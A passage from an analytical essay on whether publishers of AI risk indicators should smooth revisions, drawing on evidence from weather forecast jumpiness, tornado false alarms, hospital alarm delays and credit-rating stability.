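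Over whole sequences of forecasts, total movement did correlate with average error, at 0.54 to 0.67 depending on the centre. When the researchers removed the overall trend and left only the flip-flops, the correlation was between −0.30 and −0.01. The first correlation probably arises because a forecast that starts far from the truth has a large average error and has to move a long way to reach it.

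A moderate correlation between jumps and errors can also arise when the forecasts are useless. Pappenberger and colleagues show this geometrically, and the algebra is short. Let f be the latest forecast, g the previous one and a the outcome, all unrelated to one another and with the same variance, σ². The jump is f − g and the error is f − a. They share the term f, so their covariance is σ², and each has a variance of 2σ². The correlation is

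σ² / 2σ² = ½

ECMWF reports that the correlation for temperatures at Heathrow rises towards 0.5 as forecasts reach further ahead, which matches what this calculation predicts as forecasts lose skill.

Even skilful forecasts can be jumpy. Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2025), in *Skill and consistency of ECMWF forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone genesis*, studied forecasts of whether a tropical storm would form. In half of the cases where one did form, the first signs appeared at least seven days ahead, but strong signals often came less than three days ahead. The forecasts jumped most in the central and eastern Atlantic, where they were more skilful, and when the first signal came early. An early signal leaves more time for later forecasts to weaken or strengthen it than one first detected on the last day.

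Earlier forecasts still have some value. ECMWF found that a forecast 12 or 24 hours older was better than the latest one about 15% of the time at two days ahead and about 40% of the time at six. It also compared three successive forecasts of rain (more than 2 mm in 24 hours) at Volkel, in the Netherlands, with the actual rainfall between October 2007 and September 2010.

| Forecast 108 hours ahead | 96 hours ahead | 84 hours ahead | Occasions | How often rain fell |
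|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | Dry | 598 | 6% |
| Rain | Dry | Dry | 66 | 15% |
| Dry | Rain | Dry | 46 | 22% |
| Rain | Rain | Dry | 43 | 30% |
| Dry | Dry | Rain | 59 | 36% |
| Rain | Dry | Rain | 27 | 44% |
| Dry | Rain | Rain | 43 | 47% |
| Rain | Rain | Rain | 157 | 74% |

When the latest forecast was for rain, rain fell 59% of the time. That figure was 36% if the two earlier forecasts had both been dry and 74% if both had been wet. A flip-flop from rain to dry and back to rain was about as reliable as the sequence dry, rain, rain. Reliability depended on how many of the forecasts predicted rain and how recent those were, and the reversal itself made little difference.

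These were single runs, and an ensemble already captures some of this uncertainty. Even so, two papers by Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier support filtering. *On the usefulness of considering the run-to-run variability* found that past runs could improve a French rainfall ensemble that is updated four times a day. The later paper, *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?* (2025), measures how persistently a risk appears from run to run. Adding this measure to the latest probability made the forecasts significantly more reliable.

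### What forecasters do with a jump

ECMWF's guide tells forecasters to avoid sudden changes, because the next run may return to the earlier value. Its suggested methods include pooling the last two or three ensembles into a larger one and following the ensemble's average instead of a single run. Both are forms of filtering. The guide also says that reducing a large change can be the best course, which is smoothing if the forecaster believes the full change is correct.

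ECMWF is much less favourable to ignoring a jump altogether. In a training exercise, students saw four successive temperature forecasts and had to produce their own. ECMWF gave its lowest rating to dismissing the latest forecast as unlikely and going back to the one before, and it also rated extending the trend poorly.

In a case from Belgrade, the main ECMWF run on 19 December 2012 predicted cold air over south-eastern Europe for Christmas Day, and a day later it predicted warm air. Hewson uses the case to teach that a big jump can mean the system "is arriving more quickly at the right solution". ECMWF concludes that a forecaster would have been right to follow the jump but should have attached a large margin of error, because the ensemble was still widely spread afterwards.

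The US National Hurricane Center gives continuity more weight. Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues (2024) state in *Improved “First-Guess” Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* that the center's official forecasts must maintain continuity to keep public confidence. To avoid the "windshield-wiper effect", in which the predicted track sweeps one way and then back, forecasters there sometimes move the official track less than the models suggest.

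According to Zelinsky and colleagues, the official forecasts match or beat the best individual models in both accuracy and consistency. Holding back on revisions may still reduce accuracy. The forecasters also draw on many models and their own experience, which should make a forecast both steadier and more accurate, and this could hide the loss. To measure it, the center would have to compare the accuracy of each official forecast with that of the forecast its forecasters would have issued if they had ignored the previous one.

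The center is developing an automated "first guess" that combines model output with measures of consistency, much as a human forecaster would. It should show forecasters how large a change the evidence supports and leave them more time to explain the hazard. If the center also archived first guesses made without the continuity adjustment, it could make that comparison too.

Australian data suggest that forecasts can still jump when forecasters are cautious about changing them. Griffiths, Foley and colleagues (2018) report in *Flip-Flop Index* that forecasters are reluctant to change a published forecast if it might change back. Yet when the Bureau of Meteorology compared its official wind-direction forecasts with an automated blend of models, the blend was steadier. For southern Australia in winter 2020, the index for the last three days exceeded 30 degrees in 2.5% of official sequences and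 0.5% of automated ones. The blend was also slightly more accurate at that range. The official forecasts may have been less steady partly because forecasters chose which models to trust each day, so a change of model could move the forecast even if the weather outlook hadn't changed. The results helped persuade the bureau to rely more on the automated blend.

### A storm in Washington and a cold spell in Paris

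The Washington windstorm of October 2016 is a less clear-cut example of a withheld downgrade than Burgeno and Joslyn's short account suggests. In *A Deeper Look at Saturday's Storm*, the forecaster Mass (2016) describes how run after run on Tuesday and Wednesday showed the remains of Typhoon Songda becoming as deep as the Columbus Day Storm, the region's most famous windstorm. Mass took the threat seriously partly because the runs agreed. On Thursday, virtually all the models changed to predict a much weaker and more compact storm.

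That morning, the National Weather Service's Seattle office gave a one in three chance that the storm's centre would cross the Washington coast, which would mean a historic windstorm. It gave a two in three chance that the centre would pass further offshore and bring inland areas only the winds they get a couple of times each storm season. The storm passed offshore, about 60 miles west of the track in most models. Gusts in Seattle were mostly 30 to 40 miles an hour, compared with a forecast of 40 to 60.

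The office had published lower odds two days before the storm, but many people still prepared for the worst case. Some media outlets kept predicting another Columbus Day Storm, shoppers emptied stores, and organisations cancelled events on Friday night, when there was no threat. Mass blames meteorologists, himself included, for failing to communicate the change. Afterwards the Seattle office wrote, in a post quoted by HeraldNet, "Yes, our forecast did not turn out as predicted", and said it hoped people would not ignore future warnings.

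Forecasters also had some reason to hesitate late in the week. CW3E (2016), a summary by a research centre at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, shows that the US model's predicted track moved closer to shore as the storm approached. That shift increased the danger to Washington, even though the storm itself now looked weaker. A faster downgrade would not have removed the 60-mile error, which Mass considers normal for a forecast made a day ahead. The case is therefore only modest evidence against withholding a downgrade, and better evidence that a publisher should announce a fall in risk as prominently as it announced the rise.

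Examples of successful waiting are harder to find, because when a forecaster holds back a change and the next run reverses it, the public sees nothing and nobody writes about it. The closest example is the Paris forecasts for 8 December 2016. A forecaster who had stayed at 5 or 6°C while the model dropped to −2°C would have ended within about two degrees of the final forecasts and spared users a drop and a recovery in the forecast.

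However, waiting for a few runs to agree would not have worked in Paris. The cold forecasts lasted three days, or about six runs, so a forecaster who waited for three cold runs in a row would have switched to the cold forecast and then had to switch back. The cold runs also had a much narrower spread than those before and after, which made them look unusually certain. A larger margin of error would have prepared users for the reversal.

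Waiting did little harm in Paris because the date was still more than a week away. In Washington, waiting a day from Friday would have meant waiting until the storm arrived. Forecasters in both places knew how much time was left, but publishers of AI risk indicators usually don't, so they can't assume a delay will be harmless.

### Whether inconsistency is useful

In a paper subtitled "curse or blessing?", Pappenberger and colleagues argue that jumps in flood forecasts are some of each. A run of similar forecasts can give forecasters false confidence in their model and leave them unprepared for a sudden change. Jumps make them look at earlier runs, other models and the rest of the ensemble, where they may find a possibility they had missed. But Pappenberger and colleagues admit that they would rather have no jumps at all.

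This is compatible with the weak link between jumpiness and error. A jump can be a good reason to check a forecast even if it doesn't reliably measure how wrong the forecast is. A lack of jumps is no reason to skip the check, as the steady runs before the Washington storm illustrate.

Pappenberger and colleagues also show how a warning can stay steady without hiding disagreement between successive forecasts. In their Severn example, they propose a warning on 26 March that a flood is possible between 31 March and 4 April. This warning would stay in force until 28 March, when forecasters would narrow it to 1 April. The message hardly changes because it covers the range of plausible outcomes from the start. An AI forecaster could likewise lead with a range of dates instead of a single year.

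Flood services also tend to raise warning levels as the danger grows and lower them only after the crisis has passed. This extreme form of hysteresis suits floods because the crisis ends within days. AI risk may have no clear end, so an alert that can only rise would eventually stop being informative.

### What the records leave out

Operating records contain forecasts and outcomes, but not readers' reactions. They can show that smoothing makes a forecast less accurate, or that a better ensemble jumps less, but not whether either change affects readers' trust. McLay's simulation of the cost of jumps cannot show this either, because its decision-maker always uses the forecast.

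Forecasters' opinions are a poor substitute for evidence about how the public responds to warnings. *Perceptions about social science among NWS warning coordination meteorologists* (Sherman-Morris, Lussenden and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the staff who coordinate warnings at US weather offices, and asked about false alarms, hype and message consistency as possible problems. Among the 61 who replied, the highest-rated research topics were how to communicate a message effectively and why people don't act during a warning. The survey shows that people who issue warnings want better evidence of this kind, but it doesn't provide any.

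Complaints are also misleading. Hewson notes that ECMWF often hears from users about unwanted jumps. Users can see a jump in the published forecasts, but they won't know that a forecaster held back a change unless someone tells them. Complaints about jumps will therefore outnumber complaints about smoothing even if smoothing does more harm.

We can't tell how much of the criticism after the Washington storm was due to the slow downgrade and how much to the forecast being wrong. Laboratory participants usually reacted worse to a wrong forecast than to a changed one. A weather service could separate the two effects by randomly assigning users to receive either full or smoothed revisions, then recording over several seasons who still acted on its warnings.

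## False alarms and alarm fatigue in tornado warnings and hospitals

A publisher may smooth an indicator for fear of crying wolf, a phrase that conflates three problems with different causes. People may stop believing warnings because most have proved false. They may respond slowly because there are too many to deal with, which is alarm fatigue. They may also be unsure what to do when a warning is issued, withdrawn and reissued.

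Disbelief depends on the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false, and confusion depends on how often the warning reverses. Fatigue depends more on the number of alarms than on the ratio. A monitor that sounds 200 times a day with 180 false alarms has the same ratio as one that sounds ten times with nine false alarms, but it is far more tiring.

Smoothing helps most with reversals, because it flattens the swings that switch an alert on and off. It also reduces the number of alerts by removing those caused by brief peaks. It lowers the false-alarm ratio only if alerts from brief peaks are false more often than alerts from lasting ones, and then it works much like a higher warning threshold, causing more late or missed warnings. Smoothing can't prevent all false alarms. If a calibrated forecaster warns when the chance of a flood is 25%, three in four of those warnings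 will be false however steady the forecasts are.

### Tornado warnings and casualties

Tornado warnings are the best place to look for whether false alarms make people stop believing warnings. The US National Weather Service tells people to shelter as soon as it issues a tornado warning, and about three quarters of these warnings are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. They found this effect with every area and period they used to define the local ratio.

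The study did not observe whether anyone took shelter, so disbelief is only one possible explanation. Radar coverage is another. *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* (Cho and Kurdzo, 2019) found that better coverage is associated with fewer false alarms and fewer unwarned tornadoes. People in areas with poor radar may therefore die because warnings come late or not at all. But Simmons and Sutter accounted for the length of advance warning, which weakens this explanation.

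### What people noticed and what they did

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone, each within a few weeks of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. After the researchers controlled for other factors, the official ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were.

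The actual false alarm ratio predicted whether people acted on tornado warnings. A ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Puzzlingly, people's own impression of the ratio didn't predict whether they acted, although in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, people stop responding after they notice the false alarms.

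Disagreement about what a false alarm is may explain part of the puzzle. When people were asked to define one, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of those spoke of lies. The weather service does not tell the public when a warning has proved false, so people have to judge for themselves. That can be hard even when the forecast event occurs. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a storm in which one buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres, while flooding and damage on shore depended on the tide and the shape of the coast. Someone whose street stayed dry could easily remember the warning as a false alarm.

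Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached the opposite conclusion from four online surveys of about 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States. Participants estimated the local false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, but it was about 87%. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings in their county predicted whether they said they had acted on a past alert. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with odds about 0.8% higher for each percentage point in their estimate. Perhaps people who take shelter are more likely to notice when no tornado comes.

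Participants also reported more relief and gratitude, and no more anger, after a false alarm than during a warning. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. These are people's predictions of their own behaviour, which tend to be too favourable.

### Why the surveys disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies if both estimated their margins of error correctly. For a ten-point rise in the official false alarm ratio, Trainor and colleagues' 95% interval is a fall of 6% to 29% in the odds of acting. Lim and colleagues' interval runs from a 3% fall to a 15% rise in their first two surveys, and from a 6% fall to a 13% rise in the other two.

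However, Trainor and colleagues' margin is probably too narrow. Their 804 interviews came from 17 places, so they had at most 17 false-alarm ratios to compare, and anything else that differed between those places could distort the result. Two of the 17 events were themselves false alarms. Each raised the local ratio, which included the year of the event, and may also have given residents less reason to shelter because the storm looked harmless. The analysis did not adjust for storm strength. Only 11% of the numbers called produced an interview, and the sample had too many women and older people.

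Lim and colleagues' survey had the opposite weakness and could easily have missed a real effect. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false, which left little room for the false-alarm ratio to vary upwards. The average county had received only about 12 or 13 warnings in that time, so its ratio was a noisy measure, and this kind of noise pulls an estimated effect towards zero. Participants were also recalling what they had done on some past occasion, whereas Trainor and colleagues had asked about a storm in the previous few weeks.

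A change in the warnings may help explain why the effect in the casualty data is so strong. Until October 2007, the weather service warned whole counties. It then began drawing warnings around individual storms, and Cho and Kurdzo calculate that the average warned area shrank to about 40% of its former size. All of Simmons and Sutter's data come from the earlier period, when a false alarm reached many people who were nowhere near the storm. After the change, a county's false-alarm ratio included many warnings that didn't cover a given resident. That mismatch affects both surveys, so it cannot explain why they disagree.

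The casualty study has the most data, and its death counts don't depend on anyone's memory. Its results make a cry-wolf effect more likely than not, but neither survey shows that people keep count of false alarms and trust warnings less. None of the three studies is a good test of alarm fatigue, because two or three warnings a year are too few to tire anyone.

A publisher who smooths revisions to protect trust also has to consider missed events. Trainor and colleagues report that *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the weather service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to act on future warnings. To the public, an alert that smoothing delays until after the event is a missed event.

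### Raising the warning threshold

If false alarms make people ignore warnings, a forecaster might do better to warn less often. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, used the cost-loss model to work out how much less. They first applied it to the fable. Responding to a cry costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. His advice would still be good if as many as 90% of his cries were false.

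To add disbelief to the model, suppose the forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forecaster warns when the probability is above w, and people follow a fraction q of the warnings. With costs measured in units of L, and c standing for C/L, the average cost is

J = ½ + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2

The ½ is the cost of never protecting. Warnings come on a fraction 1 − w of occasions. Following each one costs c, and following them all avoids a loss of (1 − w²)/2, averaged over all occasions. If q is fixed, J is lowest when w = c, which is the ordinary rule.

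Now suppose people follow more warnings when fewer are false. Roulston and Smith's simplest version sets q equal to w, so that a forecaster who warns at 10% has only 10% of warnings followed. The cost is then lowest when

c(1 − 2w) = (1 − 3w²)/2

When protection costs almost nothing, this gives w = 1/√3, or about 58%. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. For the villagers, with c at 0.1, the best threshold is about 59%. Raising the threshold to that level from 10% cuts their average cost from 0.46 to 0.33. If they followed every warning, a 10% threshold would cost them only 0.095, so most of the 0.46 comes from their disbelief, and a better threshold removes only part of that.

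The advantage of a higher threshold nearly disappears for rare dangers. Roulston and Smith repeat the calculation with forecasts that rarely give high probabilities and users with varying tolerance for false alarms. If the event is rare and the users are very intolerant, the best threshold saves less than 5%, because these users respond only when the forecaster is almost certain, which almost never happens with a rare event. The risk of an AI catastrophe is probably such a case.

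The model raises the threshold for a yes-or-no warning but doesn't change the forecast, so it also doesn't support smoothing a published probability. Roulston and Smith write that forecasters who publish only probabilities "need not, and should not" depart from their best estimates.

US tornado forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing warnings. Their underlying skill did not change, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Lim and colleagues cite figures showing that the false-alarm ratio has fallen since 2012, but forecasters also detect a smaller share of tornadoes and give less advance notice. Simmons and Sutter's results suggest that this trade-off saves few lives overall, because false alarms and short notice affected casualties by about the same amount.

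### Fewer false alarms or a stated probability

In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) tested whether people are more willing to follow advice when the threshold for giving it is higher. Students were asked to decide on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most participants received advice from a computer as well as a temperature forecast. Depending on the group, the computer advised salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the participants who received advice also saw the chance of freezing.

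The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. In the table, trust is on a six-point scale, and the cost is the average expected cost of participants' decisions.

| Threshold for advice to salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, with probability | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
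| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the threshold from the lowest to the highest cut the number of alarms by almost three quarters, but only reduced the false-alarm ratio from 68% to 53%. A publisher can therefore reduce fatigue much more easily than disbelief by warning less often. In this case, the computer also missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

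LeClerc then compared two ways of improving the advice given at 20%. Raising the threshold to 30% saved participants about $16 a night and increased trust by 0.27 points, but both differences could easily be due to chance. It made no difference to how closely they followed the advice. Adding the probability saved about $59 a night and made participants follow the advice more closely. Participants who saw the advice alone made decisions that matched it 11% more often than those of people who never saw it. This figure rose to 20% when the probability was added.

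Adding the probability raised trust by 0.41 points, which was only marginally significant. Across all four thresholds, however, the probability reliably increased trust, from 2.49 to 2.74. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that probabilities improve decisions more than a slightly lower false-alarm ratio does, but weaker evidence that they increase trust more. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) accordingly emphasise compliance and decision quality in the published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*.

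The results also suggest that Roulston and Smith's simplest assumption, that people follow warnings in proportion to the threshold, is too pessimistic. If it were right, the group advised at 30% should have complied far more than the group advised at 20%, and it didn't. But the students had only 60 nights to lose patience, and they risked only a small cash prize.

### Hospital monitors

Hospitals are a better place to study alarm fatigue, because a nurse in intensive care can hear more alarms in one shift than a tornado-prone county receives in years. Researchers have no settled definition of alarm fatigue, so it is hard to say how often it causes a missed emergency. In laboratory experiments, however, people respond worse to unreliable alarms. LeClerc reviews experiments, including one on medical diagnosis, in which people reacted more slowly when alarms were less likely to be genuine. Lim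 and colleagues cite an experiment by Bliss in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. Someone who answers one alarm in ten because one in ten is genuine will miss nine out of ten real emergencies, unless they can tell which alarms are genuine.

Hospital staff can adjust the smoothing on many monitors. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Its reading can drop because the patient's oxygen has fallen, or just because the patient has moved. Staff can often lengthen the averaging time, so each displayed reading is the mean of more seconds of data. They can also set an alarm delay, so the alarm sounds only if the reading stays below the limit for some time.

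Suppose the alarm limit is 90% and a patient's reading drops from its normal 96% to 86% for six seconds. A 16-second average falls only to about 92%, so there is no alarm. If the drop is permanent, the average crosses 90% after about ten seconds. Delaying the alarm by ten seconds would give nearly the same result in both cases, but the screen would show the true reading throughout.

A 16-second average and a ten-second alarm delay give different results when the drop in oxygen is deep. If the reading falls from 96% to 70% for four seconds, the average reaches 89.5% and the alarm sounds, but the screen never shows how low the oxygen went. With the delay, staff can see the 70% but hear no alarm. If the reading alternates between four seconds at 80% and four at 96%, the average settles at 88% and the alarm stays on, while a delay that restarts at every recovery would never let it sound. A rule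 that waits for several consecutive readings above a danger threshold has the same flaw, since an AI risk indicator that keeps crossing the threshold may never trigger it.

A short alarm delay works when most drops soon correct themselves. Suppose that five of every 100 drops are emergencies that last until someone intervenes, and the other 95 are harmless and last ten seconds on average. If the lengths of the harmless drops follow the usual exponential pattern, the share still in progress after d seconds is e^(−d/10). With a 15-second delay, that is 22%, so about 21 harmless drops still set off the alarm, along with the five emergencies. The number of alarms falls from 100 to 26, and the share of genuine alarms rises from 5% to 19%, but staff hear about each emergency 15 seconds later.

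This trade-off is worthwhile only because of the time scales. If the harmless drops lasted five minutes on average, the same delay would remove only about 5% of them. Staff would have to wait several minutes to remove most, which is too long for a patient who is short of oxygen. A delay has to be long compared with the typical harmless drop but short compared with the time a real danger takes to cause harm.

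### Whether jumps in AI indicators correct themselves

An AI indicator rarely meets both conditions. Some jumps reverse because a noisy test can score the same model high one week and lower the next. But a model that has reached a capability threshold doesn't lose the ability while the publisher waits. A jump caused by a stronger new model will usually last, since the company has little reason to withdraw the model and rivals are likely to match it.

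After a jump, an oximeter's readings tend to return to normal, so averaging them filters out noise. Jumps in a forecast don't tend to reverse if each forecast is the forecaster's best estimate, because the expected change from a best estimate is zero. An AI tracker whose jumps regularly reverse should filter its readings too.

The delay would also be much longer. The European flood service could wait for three consecutive forecasts in about a day. A quarterly AI forecast that followed the same rule would issue an alert six months after first crossing the threshold, by which time companies may have released several stronger models. The closest equivalent to a hospital's short delay is to rerun a surprising test on the same model within days. Repeated tests reduce measurement noise, although they cannot correct a flaw that all of them share.

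The hospital evidence on fatigue does not carry over easily either. A nurse can look at the patient and find out within seconds whether an alarm was genuine, and most people learn by the end of the day whether a tornado struck. Published AI warnings are too infrequent to tire readers as hospital monitors tire nurses, but it may stay unclear for years whether a warning was right. Readers may count every unresolved warning as a false one, as critics do when they accuse AI companies of crying wolf. Residents misjudged the false-alarm ratio for tornadoes even though they could check the outcomes, and those who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. The reputation of an organization that publishes AI warnings may likewise depend more on whether readers already trust it than on its record.

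Smoothing would not settle any of these open warnings. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends including uncertainty in every warning and explaining to the public why false alarms and near misses happened. A publisher of AI risk indicators could attach a probability and a review date to each warning. On that date, it would report whether the danger had appeared, whether safeguards might have prevented it, and whether the original estimate still looked reasonable.

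## Credit ratings: an indicator smoothed on purpose

Credit rating agencies smooth their rating changes as a stated policy, and researchers have measured the downsides. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade companies and governments by how likely they are to repay their debts. S&P's grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB down to C, and most have plus and minus versions. Each step on the scale is called a notch. Borrowers rated BBB− or above are "investment grade", and those below are "speculative grade", or junk.

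### Rating through the cycle

A company's risk of default usually rises in a recession and falls in the recovery. Rating agencies try to keep these swings out of their ratings by "rating through the cycle". They grade a borrower's lasting credit quality, and change the grade only when a shift looks likely to persist.

Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness*, divide this method into two parts. The first is the choice to measure only the lasting part of the risk, and an agency can do this while still publishing its best estimate of that part in full. The second, which is smoothing, is a reluctance to change a grade even after the lasting risk has changed.

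The agencies don't publish their rule, so Altman and Rijken inferred it. They built a statistical model from six facts about each company, such as its retained earnings and the value of its shares relative to its debts. They then looked for the rule that made the model's grades change most like S&P's did between 1981 and 2001. Under the best-matching rule, a grade doesn't change until credit quality is 1.8 notches away from it. The grade then moves 70% of the way if quality has fallen, or 60% if quality has risen.

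Suppose a company's quality falls 2 notches below its grade. Ignoring rounding, the agency cuts the grade by 1.4 notches, which leaves the company 0.6 notches below its new grade. A further fall of 1.2 notches will trigger another cut, but quality would have to rise by 2.4 notches to trigger an upgrade. Downgrades therefore tend to follow downgrades, which is the predictable pattern that Nordhaus's test detects. S&P's average downgrade was about 1.6 notches, and the grade typically fell by roughly another 0.3 notches over the next two years. After an upgrade, the grade typically rose further by a similar amount.

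### Why the agencies do it

Many investors follow rules tied to credit ratings. A pension fund may tell its manager to hold only investment-grade bonds, so the manager has to sell when an agency downgrades a bond to junk. If the agency restores the rating a month later, the fund may buy the bond back and pay dealing costs twice. *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (Cantor and Mann, 2006), a Moody's study of its own ratings, gives such costs as the main reason for keeping ratings stable.

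*Understanding Moody's Corporate Bond Ratings And Rating Process* (Fons, Cantor and Mahoney, 2002) gives two further reasons for Moody's smoothing its ratings. A mistaken downgrade can help cause the default it predicts, because lenders may stop lending to the company. Reversals also look bad, because most people in the market would treat an upgrade followed within three months by a downgrade as evidence of a "mistake".

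In January 2002 Moody's suggested changing its ratings faster in response to news. It dropped the idea after more than 35 meetings with investors, borrowers, regulators and others, because they wanted stable ratings. In surveys, however, investors have preferred more responsive ratings. Altman and Rijken cite a 1998 survey in which 70% said ratings should reflect recent changes in default risk, even changes likely to reverse within a year.

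The two findings are easier to reconcile if the demand for stability comes mostly from the rules. Fons and colleagues report that some investors care about ratings more because of their portfolio guidelines than as a guide to buying and selling. Cantor and Mann acknowledge that these investors could get the same relief by changing the guidelines.

Moody's also has a financial reason to avoid reversals. Löffler (2011), in *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, found that Moody's share price reacted negatively to rating reversals but not consistently to defaults by highly rated borrowers. An agency guided by its share price would therefore try harder to avoid reversing ratings than to avoid giving high ratings to borrowers that later default.

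### What stability costs

Altman and Rijken compared S&P's grades with those of a model that predicts default within a year and updates without delay. In a typical quarter, S&P changed about 6% of its grades and the model changed about 40%. They estimate that rating through the cycle makes changes 7.4 times rarer, with a factor of 5 due to the reluctance to change grades and 1.5 due to the focus on lasting risk. Their earlier paper, *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (2004), also found that the reluctance mattered more. A third paper, *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics* (2005), puts the total factor at 3.5 and attributes it equally to the two causes, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

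The method delayed downgrades by 0.56 years and upgrades by 0.79 years. It also made the grades worse at predicting defaults, especially over short horizons. Researchers measure this with the accuracy ratio, which is 100% if every borrower that defaulted had a lower grade than every borrower that didn't, and zero if the grades are no better than random. For defaults within a year, rating through the cycle lowered the ratio by 8 points, and smoothing caused half of that loss. The analysts' better information recovered 2 points. For defaults within six years, the loss was only 2.5 points and the analysts' advantage was 3.5, so S&P slightly outperformed a model built for that horizon.

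*Avoiding the rating bounce* (Löffler, 2002) simulates the policy that Moody's describes, which is to change a grade only when a reversal is unlikely. Credit quality in the simulation moves at random, and each grade covers a band 0.9 units wide, where one unit is a typical year's change. Without the policy, the agency downgrades as soon as quality falls below the edge of a band, and a tiny recovery then reverses the change. If the agency instead waits until the chance of quality returning within six months is below 20%, it downgrades only once quality is 0.6 units past the edge. Quality must then fall another 0.9 units for the next downgrade, or rise 1.2 units for an upgrade.

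The simulated company starts with a 0.94% chance of defaulting within a year. The last column gives the median chance one month before its first downgrade.

| Agency changes a grade if the chance of reversal is | Grades unchanged after a year | Second changes that reverse the first | Default risk before first downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything (no policy) | 35% | 72% | 1.04% |
| Below 30% within three months | 38% | 51% | 1.16% |
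| Below 20% within six months | 55% | 37% | 1.30% |
| Below 10% within a year | 87% | 20% | 2.41% |

Löffler reports the third column as the number of continuing changes per reversal, which rises from 0.39 to 4.01. In actual ratings of new bonds between 1970 and 1985, that number averaged about 1.75, close to the 1.71 under the 20% rule. The strictest policy nearly eliminates flip-flops, but the company's default risk more than doubles before the agency acts. Even the 20% rule is slower than reviewing each company only twice a year with no policy, in which case default risk is 1.16% before the first downgrade.

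Cantor and Mann made a similar comparison with real data on 2,820 borrowers between 1999 and 2005. Their benchmark was grades calculated from share prices and debts. These grades changed 18 times for every change by Moody's. They had an accuracy ratio of 84.6% for defaults within a year, but only 13.7% of them stayed the same for a year. Moody's ratings had an accuracy ratio slightly above 80%, and 78% of them stayed the same for a year.

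They then tested ways of steadying the calculated grades. One rule changed the published grade only when it differed enough from the calculated grade, and another only when the difference had lasted long enough. For any given accuracy, the size rule gave steadier grades, and adding a duration test didn't help. To match the stability of Moody's ratings, the size rule needed a gap of five notches, and it was then slightly less accurate than Moody's. This is a fair defence of the agency's analysts, although the agency was judging itself. The result is also evidence against waiting for several readings in a row before revising an indicator, at least when readings arrive monthly and changes tend to last.

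### A second, faster signal

Since the early 1990s, agencies have published quicker signals alongside their ratings. An outlook of positive, negative or stable gives the likely direction of a rating over roughly the next 18 months. A watchlist names borrowers whose ratings are under review, usually for about 90 days, after which the agency either changes the rating or confirms it.

Hamilton (2006), in *The Information Value of Credit Rating Outlooks*, studied these signals for 7,431 borrowers rated by Moody's between 1995 and 2005. About 61% of reviews for downgrade ended in a downgrade. If Moody's had cut the grade immediately instead of opening a review, the other 39% would have looked like false alarms or reversals. A review lets Moody's warn early without having to reverse a grade later.

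Hamilton also found that moving the grade by two notches for a review and one for a positive or negative outlook raised the accuracy ratio for defaults within five years from 66.2% to 71.1%. That 4.9-point gain is larger than the 2.5 points that Altman and Rijken attribute to rating through the cycle over six years, though the two studies used different agencies and periods. Once Hamilton took reviews and outlooks into account, the tendency of downgrades to follow downgrades virtually disappeared, so Moody's had in effect already told readers which grades were out of date.

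Reviews and outlooks recover less of the lost time. A 90-day review covers a little under half of the seven-month delay in downgrades. Negative outlooks last about a year on average and could cover the whole delay, but they are weaker evidence of an imminent change. Prices for insurance against default also show that reviews come late. They moved by the equivalent of about one notch over the 90 days before and after a review began, and almost half of that move came before the announcement.

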